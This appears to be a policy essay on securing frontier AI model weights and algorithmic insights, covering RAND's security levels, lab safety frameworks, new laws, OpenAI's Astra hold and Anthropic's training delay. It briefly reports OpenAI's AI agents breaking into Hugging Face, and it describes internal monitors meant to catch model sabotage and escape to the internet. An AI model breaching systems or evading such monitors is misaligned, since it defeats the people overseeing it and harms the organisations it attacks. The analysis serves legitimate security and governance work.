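A lab could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the algorithmic insights needed to make the next model. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's framework for securing these insights, which lists 44 routes by which they can leak and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the weight security levels. A lab that wants to protect an insight also needs a suitable security level for its weights, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The two levels can still differ. For example, a lab might choose SL4 for its weights and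 only ISL2 for its insights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use each level to describe how the whole organisation should protect the insights it considers sensitive. They don't assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight, because locking up the code would not protect a training recipe that is also in documents and people's memories.

ISL1 and ISL2 are close to good practice at any technology company, and many labs may already meet them. ISL3 requires the lab to formally classify information by sensitivity, divide its network into separate parts, check its suppliers and run a programme to detect insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could do this and still look like a normal company.

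### Why compartments slow research

The main idea from ISL2 to ISL5 is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information so that fewer people know all of it and fewer machines hold it. For example, at the 0.1% yearly chance of a leak per person used earlier, a training recipe that 200 people know has about an 18% chance of leaking in a year. If the lab divides the recipe into four parts and tells each part to only 50 people, each part has about a 5% chance of leaking, and the chance that all four leak is less than one in 100,000.

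These invented figures make the method look better than it is. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 18%, and one part may be enough to help a skilled competitor. Someone also has to put the parts together, so a few senior people will still know everything. The most valuable ideas may be too small to split, such as the attention mechanism, which participants in RAND's workshop thought could leak in a phone call.

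Compartments protect a lab's secrets by limiting who can discuss them, but the same limits block conversations that might lead to new ideas. In a group of 200 people, 19,900 pairs of colleagues could discuss the recipe. Splitting the group into four separate teams of 50 reduces that to 4,900 pairs.

At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab also has to work in isolated facilities shielded against eavesdropping, vet staff to government standards, and restrict how researchers travel and communicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to disrupt work more than the corresponding levels of weight security. A lab can guard a file while researchers use it from outside, but it can't separate researchers from what they know, so it has to restrict the researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that some of these measures may be impossible without government help. They take no position on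 whether the protection is worth the drawbacks, or on which insights a lab should keep secret.

### What the December ratings mean

The December ratings put the two labs just below SL3, the level designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so the labs may not reliably stop those attackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Some accounts of the ratings make the labs sound safer than they are. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, writes that the ratings suggest the labs can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers.

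The ratings rest on unnamed sources, but the evidence about Anthropic is better. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. This admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. That claim is less credible, because Anthropic has a reason to say this about its competitors and knows less about their security than its own.

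Outsiders would have trouble judging whether a lab is at SL3 or slightly below it, because they can't easily see who may approve access to the weights, whether the lab has planted decoys, or how closely it watches its staff. Neither Daily Sabah's summary of the report nor Gupta's explains who carried out the assessments or how much of the labs' systems they had seen. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about the SL3 benchmark itself, with some thinking it should be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 therefore matters less than the agreement that neither lab is close to SL4.

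Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to labs' internal systems so that they can assess both the models and the safeguards around them, according to ProtoThema. This could make future ratings more reliable.

The 2026 break-ins are another check on the ratings. At SL3, a lab's suppliers should be about as secure as the lab itself, yet Cathedral got into Anthropic through another company's business software. Hacktron got into OpenAI through a forum running an outdated component, although even SL1 requires fairly frequent software updates. Neither group is known to have reached any weights. Both labs may protect their weights better than their other systems, as RAND recommends. If so, a rating for weights is weak evidence of how well they protect their insights.

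### What the labs have changed

According to a 2025 Financial Times story relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel, OpenAI began restricting information inside the company in the summer of 2024, a practice it calls "tenting". Employees working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared offices. The company also moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections to systems holding model weights. It sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

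Several of these measures resemble parts of SL3 and SL4, and tenting is a form of compartmentalisation. But they evidently did not cover everything, given the shared code repository that Reuters described. OpenAI may have tented its most important projects and left the rest open. ProtoThema reports that after the December ratings, OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

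Anthropic's most recent changes are more disruptive. A spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. That is a significant delay for a company whose competitors are at most months behind. The tighter rules for development computers are probably the most relevant to SL3, because anyone who takes over an engineer's machine can act as an insider.

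The reported ratings do not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In the acknowledgements of the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues thank current security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but nobody they identify with Meta or xAI. This is weak evidence about who is preparing for SL5, because the list was unfinished and a lab can improve its security without contributing to the standard.

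### Whether any lab can hold out against a leading state

The specialists RAND interviewed were deeply divided on how well security measures can stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the measures in SL3 were enough to stop every kind of attacker. Others claimed that no system could be a significant obstacle to a leading state's top-priority operation. The disagreement is hard to settle because the best evidence about such operations is secret.

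Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which invested heavily in security. Cutting a network off from the internet does not always protect it either, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz showed. Weights are also vulnerable in use, because even with the protections in the draft standard, they are unencrypted inside the chips while the model runs.

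Security can be worth having even if it eventually fails. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers at Natanz set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get one mechanic inside. They succeeded, but because the plant was isolated from the internet, they had to do much more work than an online attack would have needed.

In the decision model's earlier example, a state spends $10 million for a chance at a $2 billion prize, so the attack pays if it has more than a 0.5% chance of success. If better security forces the state to spend $1 billion, the limit for the largest class of operation, it needs more than a 50% chance. But some of that money would cover tools the state already has. If the extra cost were only $100 million, the attack would break even at a 5% chance of success, which is the state's chance in the example.

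The main constraint on leading intelligence services may not be money, because they mount their largest operations against only a handful of targets. Attacking a lab at SL4 would take one of those operations, so the services would have to weigh it against military and diplomatic targets. They can attack a lab at SL3 routinely, so it lacks this protection.

This argument is weakest for a lab whose model could decide a contest between great powers, since a government would willingly use one of its largest operations against that lab. Such a lab would need SL5 and probably can't reach it alone. Rosen said that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist expertise from the US government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the labs and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Gupta quotes both). Nevo,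 who led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

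## Rules that tie security to capability

So far the labs have mostly decided for themselves when to raise their security, through documents called frontier safety policies. The non-profit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had one.

A lab with such a policy defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the lab can't rule that out, the lab must have a specified level of protection in place before proceeding with the model. For example, a lab might find that biology students can use its new model to make a dangerous pathogen they couldn't make without it. Its policy might then require it to secure the model's weights against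 criminal gangs before selling access.

A thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them, so it matters a great deal which step the policy requires the lab to stop. If the policy only blocks release, a lab could train a model and use it internally for months with poor security without breaking its own rule.

The tests also rarely give a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, as Jared Kaplan explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*.

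### What a threshold leaves out

In the decision model, a capability threshold tracks only part of V, the value of the prize, because it measures the harm that someone could do with the AI model. Suppose a lab's best AI model stays the same for a year while AI tools cut the cost of attacks to a tenth. In the earlier example, this was enough to make the criminal group attack. But the AI model has crossed no new threshold, so the lab's policy would not require more protection. Nor would it require more if a government added the lab to its short list of top-priority targets.

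Thresholds are also a poor guide to protecting things other than the model. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room would have been equally useful to a spy however well OpenAI's models did on a biology test. Thresholds also don't reflect what a model has discovered, such as a flaw in widely used encryption.

Labs still have a good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test their own models but can't observe a foreign government's plans. A lab that waited for evidence of a state attack would probably act too late, because spies often go unnoticed for months. Capability is also a reasonable guide to how bad a theft would be, but a lab needs a separate estimate of who is likely to attempt one.

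### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to combining the two. Its third major version took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July. The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

The lowest threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic science degree make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced in May 2025. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred or so specialists who can design new weapons of this kind. The highest covers models that could automate the work of large research teams, including AI research.

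For both of the higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the RAND level meant to stop routine operations by leading intelligence services. It adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Labs that all accepted such a regime would not need to protect their weights from each other.

Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. For new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research and a central record of its AI development, which its AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage.

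Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from the attackers ASL-3 security was meant to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, where previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model.

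This follows from the threshold, which is about weapons. But the argument leaves out employees who might steal a model to help a competitor or a government. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

Anthropic has found the research threshold particularly hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain in total, and doubling the speed would raise that to 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the speed test does not count a model that merely keeps progress from slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without it. This makes sense for a rule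 about runaway progress, but such a model would be very valuable to a thief whose own research had stalled, so the most valuable weights in the world could still not meet this test.

According to the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly cross the research threshold as soon as early 2027. Its main goal for hardening its internal systems against theft has a deadline of 1 July 2027. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

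### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. A model reaches the High threshold for hacking if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction.

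Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs strong security controls, and OpenAI must have effective safeguards before releasing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework had no standard for Critical models. The framework told OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had written a standard. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change.

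Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, adds lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some protections before a model reaches any critical level.

The update also introduced Security Level 2+, whose name suggests it is somewhat stricter than RAND's SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the new level but found the new section on governance thin, because the framework still relies mainly on the company's own judgement. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before Google DeepMind releases a model generally. This approval comes late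 for preventing theft, since a model can be stolen before its release.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; potential for AI sabotage; automated research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | A Critical Capability Level, with lower tracked levels in some areas |
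| Security required | At least ASL-3; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry at the higher thresholds | Strong controls at High; no standard yet written for Critical | A security level for each threshold, now including Security Level 2+ |
| Attackers excluded | Under ASL-3: states that target the company specifically, sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state | None named | None named, but a level near SL2 is not designed to stop states |
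| If security is late | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals all have strong safeguards | No release at High; development stops at Critical until OpenAI writes a standard | No general release until a governance body approves the safety case |

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy was stricter than the one in the table. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It kept that commitment in the policy through the 2025 versions and dropped it in February 2026.

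Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. US policy had shifted towards competition and growth. One company might also be unable to provide the protections required at the highest levels, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". If one lab paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab would lose influence over how the field develops.

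An invented example shows how far this applies to theft. Three labs have equally good models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights within a year. If the chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that a thief gets at least one model. If one lab cuts its risk to 5%, the overall chance falls only to about 53%. If all three do, it falls to about 14%. So a single lab can't solve the problem, as Anthropic says, but it can still lower the overall chance by 12 percentage points. If one lab is well ahead of the others, its security matters far more, because the thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

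Anthropic's remaining commitments partly follow this logic. If Anthropic clearly leads with a model that has crossed the research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risks, or until it loses the lead. If every close competitor has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. Otherwise it has no duty to delay. Leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have a clear lead.

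In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he argues that people had relied on it, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between labs and between labs and governments. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change, considers the original strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz's objection is strong because Anthropic now recommends an industry-wide agreement, which would depend on labs believing each other's promises.

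Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April, and it delayed training its next model in November. But outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause.

These rules also provide limited ways to check compliance. In 2025 TIME noted that Anthropic itself judged whether it was following its policy, and that breaking it carried no outside penalty except damage to its reputation. Anthropic now commissions a review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether it has followed its main procedures. It must bring in outside experts to assess its risk report when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge. It must also show the full report to at least 200 employees, who could object if they thought it misleading.

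### OpenAI's hold on Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Earlier models had reached only High.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on the networks and tools the model could reach, and stronger protection and encryption for its weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, a program that takes actions on its own.

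The hold overlapped with others that OpenAI had imposed after its agents broke into Hugging Face some weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted runs on its research computers in which a model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

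By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the requirements. Engineers were moving safety research to the new environments first, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting. Under the new rules, a single compromised program should not be enough to give an intruder or the model access to the internet or OpenAI's other networks.

The monitoring was probably the biggest change. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff let a test continue despite a warning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

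OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after announcing the hold, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking features. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the model the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

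The episode shows that a threshold can interrupt a lab's work and set it back. It is weaker evidence that the framework caused the interruption, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident that would have pushed it to tighten security anyway. OpenAI also wrote the Critical requirements while applying them, decided which work met them, and chose the release date. In August it promised to revise the framework.

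Most of the new controls guard against the model itself or against customers who would misuse it. Some also help against theft, especially the encryption of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which OpenAI lists among the protections for Astra. But OpenAI could have introduced these controls without any increase in the threat from outsiders.

### What the law requires

The labs' policies have shaped the law. Anthropic says California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers, and GovAI describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for those rules. None of the policies in the table was written to satisfy a regulator, so OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It serves both as OpenAI's public framework under Californian law and as the summary of its security practices that the EU code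 of practice calls for.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cyber security for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance, though Meta declined to sign it. Companies that sign must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and the goal must account for its models' current and likely future capabilities. This fills part of the gap left by a pure capability threshold, because the company has to start by identifying its attackers.

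However, the code covers states only through that last, open category, so a company has some freedom to decide whether to expect attacks from them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

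California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't specify how strong an attacker the lab must be able to stop, so a lab that published modest protections and kept to them would probably comply. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, mainly for failing to publish or follow a framework or for making false statements about risk.

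SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including theft of weights that results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for years, no one could trace any death or injury to the theft, so the lab might never have to report the most damaging kind of theft.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

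Congress could override these laws, along with other state measures such as Illinois's SB 315. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have replaced much state law with federal rules. He also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill, that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. If Calvin is right, the commitments regulators can enforce are weakest for the unreleased models that a thief would most want.

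## When to start and what it costs

A safety policy can require stronger security once a model crosses a capability threshold, but labs need time to build it. The lead time, from deciding on a protection to having it work, may be days for a software update and years for an isolated data centre or a new kind of chip.

Suppose a protection takes 24 months to build, and in 12 months the lab will have a model that needs it. If work starts today, the model will be exposed for 12 months. In general, if work starts s months from now and takes B months, and the model arrives C months from now, the model is exposed for s + B − C months.

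| Work starts | Protection works from | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|
| When the model crosses the threshold | Month 36 | 24 |
| Today | Month 24 | 12 |
| A year ago | Month 12 | 0 |

When work starts at the threshold, s equals C, so the gap is the full 24 months whether the capability is one year away or ten. If the capability is one year away, starting today only cuts the gap to 12 months. The lab can also hold the model back until the protection is ready, or go ahead and accept the gap.

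Anthropic may soon face a smaller version of this problem. If its models cross the threshold for automated research in early 2027, its main work on hardening its systems, due by 1 July, could be finished up to six months after that.

### Starting on a forecast

A lab that starts early may spend money years before it needs to. The waste can be small, because the slowest parts of a project are often not the most expensive. Suppose the protection costs $300 million, but the first year's work (choosing sites, designing the network and negotiating with chip makers) costs only $30 million. A lab that does this work now risks $30 million if its forecast is wrong, and can decide about the rest a year later. The SL5 Task Force's plan takes the same approach, with the aim of letting labs reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. With that groundwork done, even a lab that waited for the threshold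 would have a gap of six months instead of 24.

AI can also advance faster than forecast. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a capability that looked 24 months away would arrive in 12, and a lab that timed its start to the old forecast would be exposed for a year. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of Anthropic. That range would leave the lab exposed for about 6 to 16 months. A lab should therefore count back from the earliest plausible arrival date, not the most likely one.

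AI may shorten some lead times, as when Anthropic uses Claude to write replacements for outside software. It will probably do less to speed up construction, staff vetting and chip production, which take longest.

### Anthropic's six-week hold

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to allow time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

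According to Mathur, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The dozens it had moved earlier came mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It hasn't said how many of the people it moved will work on security.

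Amodei (2026) argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a careful company can influence its competitors. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This may work less well for security than for other kinds of safety, since few researchers choose an employer because it restricts what they can read.

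Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A six-week hold would close only about a ninth of a 12-month gap. Six weeks is enough time to move staff and tighten access to existing machines, but not to construct a building. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

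Anthropic did, however, choose the right stage to delay for preventing theft, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release, which would have protected much less against theft. Anthropic did separately pause the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse.

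Outsiders can't check how much difference the hold made. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus about a delay of more than a month to protect weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but only Anthropic can confirm how long it was and how much it improved security.

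### OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI had already held back some of its training in August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI also put more people on security, though accounts differ. In the Reuters story on NDTV, one person said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* describes a quarter of its *product* engineers using OpenAI's Codex tool to analyse reported bugs, recreate them in controlled settings and develop fixes. In TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, a quarter of its developers only set aside some time.

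If a quarter of a company's engineers is 250 people, a month of their full-time work is 250 person-months. One day a week for a month is 50. Moving 100 people to security for a year is 1,200 person-months. These numbers are invented, but they show why the share of staff is a poor measure of effort unless the company also reports how long they stayed.

A sprint like OpenAI's is good at removing existing faults but less useful for long projects such as isolating research networks, and new code will bring new faults. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it has planned another sprint. On 2 November, it announced that researchers from Cathedral, the company that had just broken into Anthropic, would use OpenAI's models to test its defences. OpenAI is also more than quadrupling its rewards for reports of critical flaws, according to India TV, but has not published the new amounts.

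### Accepting the gap

A lab that does nothing accepts the gap by default, so it may never record this as a decision. Accepting the gap can be reasonable when a model is only slightly better than the ones anyone can download, because its theft would do little extra harm, and within months it may do none.

Waiting is harder to defend for a model that could speed up AI research or help someone build a weapon, because its theft could do lasting damage. Even then, the lab can reduce the risk while it waits by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access, or delaying wide use of the model inside the company. Johnson reports that Anthropic did the last of these with one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

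### How much to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, published the best-known model of security spending in 2002. In a simplified form, a firm faces a loss L with probability v if it spends nothing more on security. If it spends z, the probability falls to S(z). The firm should choose the z that makes this as large as possible:

[v − S(z)] × L − z

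The firm should stop spending when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of S(z), the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. For a lab with a 10% chance of a $10 billion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion and the ceiling is about $368 million.

In one of the two classes, each additional sum cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The best amount then depends on how much it costs to halve the risk:

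| Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $61 million | 0.14% |
| $100 million | $279 million | 1.4% |
| $255 million | $368 million | 3.7% |
| $500 million | $236 million | 7.2% |
| $700 million | Nothing | 10% |

Only the third lab should spend as much as the ceiling allows. A lab with cheap, effective defences can spend less, and a lab whose defences barely work should not spend money on them.

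The 37% limit doesn't always hold. Gordon and Loeb suspected that it held beyond the cases they had proved, but in 2006 Jan Willemson built a counterexample in which the best investment reaches 50% of the expected loss. When he loosened one of their assumptions, the best investment could come arbitrarily close to 100%. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved the limit for a wide family of functions in which returns diminish steadily enough.

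Spending on protection against intelligence services may not have steadily diminishing returns. An isolated network with one forgotten connection may be little better than no isolated network. Suppose a $900 million project does nothing until it is finished, then cuts the risk of a $10 billion loss from 10% to 0.5%. It prevents $950 million of expected loss, so a lab should pay for it, even though it costs 90% of the original $1 billion expected loss.

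A lab also has less reason to spend on security when other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose the same theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, because the thief uses the model for cyberattacks. If each halving of the risk costs $100 million, the lab can justify spending $279 million based on its own losses, or about $612 million counting everyone's. If each halving costs $700 million, it can justify spending nothing based on its own losses, but about $2.3 billion counting everyone's.

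The same problem affects what labs learn about defence, since much of the benefit of a published fix goes to other companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked labs, security vendors and others to share their findings and fixes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Making labs legally liable for harm their carelessness causes would also help, and Amodei wants to keep such liability alongside new regulation. But no company can pay more than it is worth, so liability would still leave a lab with too little reason to prevent the worst losses.

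### Slower research and fewer outside checks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Delay costs money because a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), made this argument about government limits on releases. The argument applies most strongly to a model the lab has already paid to train. Anthropic postponed its training run before spending most of that money, so the postponement probably cost less than delaying a finished model by six weeks would have.

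WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

The public may also lose something. IFP, an American think tank, warns that any decision to slow AI "should not be taken lightly" because better AI could bring economic growth and new cures. This objection is stronger against slowing the whole industry for years than against a six-week hold at one lab, which would delay those benefits by six weeks at most.

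Secrecy is harder to reconcile with safety, because outsiders who might catch a lab's mistakes need to see its work. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither has fully kept that promise, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide. Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's review. Limiting information to small groups of staff could also weaken internal checks. Anthropic's promise to show its full risk report to at least 200 employees, for example, would be difficult to keep if only 50 people could know what was in it.

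Each evaluator who can read everything could also leak it. At the 0.1% yearly chance of a leak per person used earlier, ten evaluators would add about one percentage point to the yearly risk. An independent check on a model that could do great harm is worth that added risk, especially if the evaluators work on the lab's own machines. The lab can also publish what its model can do and how it was tested without revealing how it was built. Protecting weights therefore conflicts with outside scrutiny much less than protecting algorithmic insights does.

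### Power in fewer hands

Tight security leaves a small group in control of the most capable models, and strict rules could keep that group small. Amodei wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can bear that delay, along with government testing and an embedded evaluator, much more easily than a smaller lab trying to catch up.

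Amodei would apply the rules only to labs at or near the frontier. This spares most small developers, but not one that is about to become a serious competitor. The cost of SL4 or SL5 would be a higher barrier than any waiting period, because it isn't lower for smaller companies. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for secure data centres that several labs share, but this would also give attackers a single, more valuable target.

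Poor security does not remedy concentrated power either. The most likely thief of a model is an intelligence service, and the public would have no say in how that service used it. People who want AI to be widely available have a better case for publishing low-risk models than for leaving models poorly secured.

### Falling behind less careful rivals

Amodei says leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of major Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. If a theft would hand the whole lead to a rival country, the delay would have to lower the chance of theft by roughly 12 to 23 percentage points to be worth it for the lead alone, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of work.

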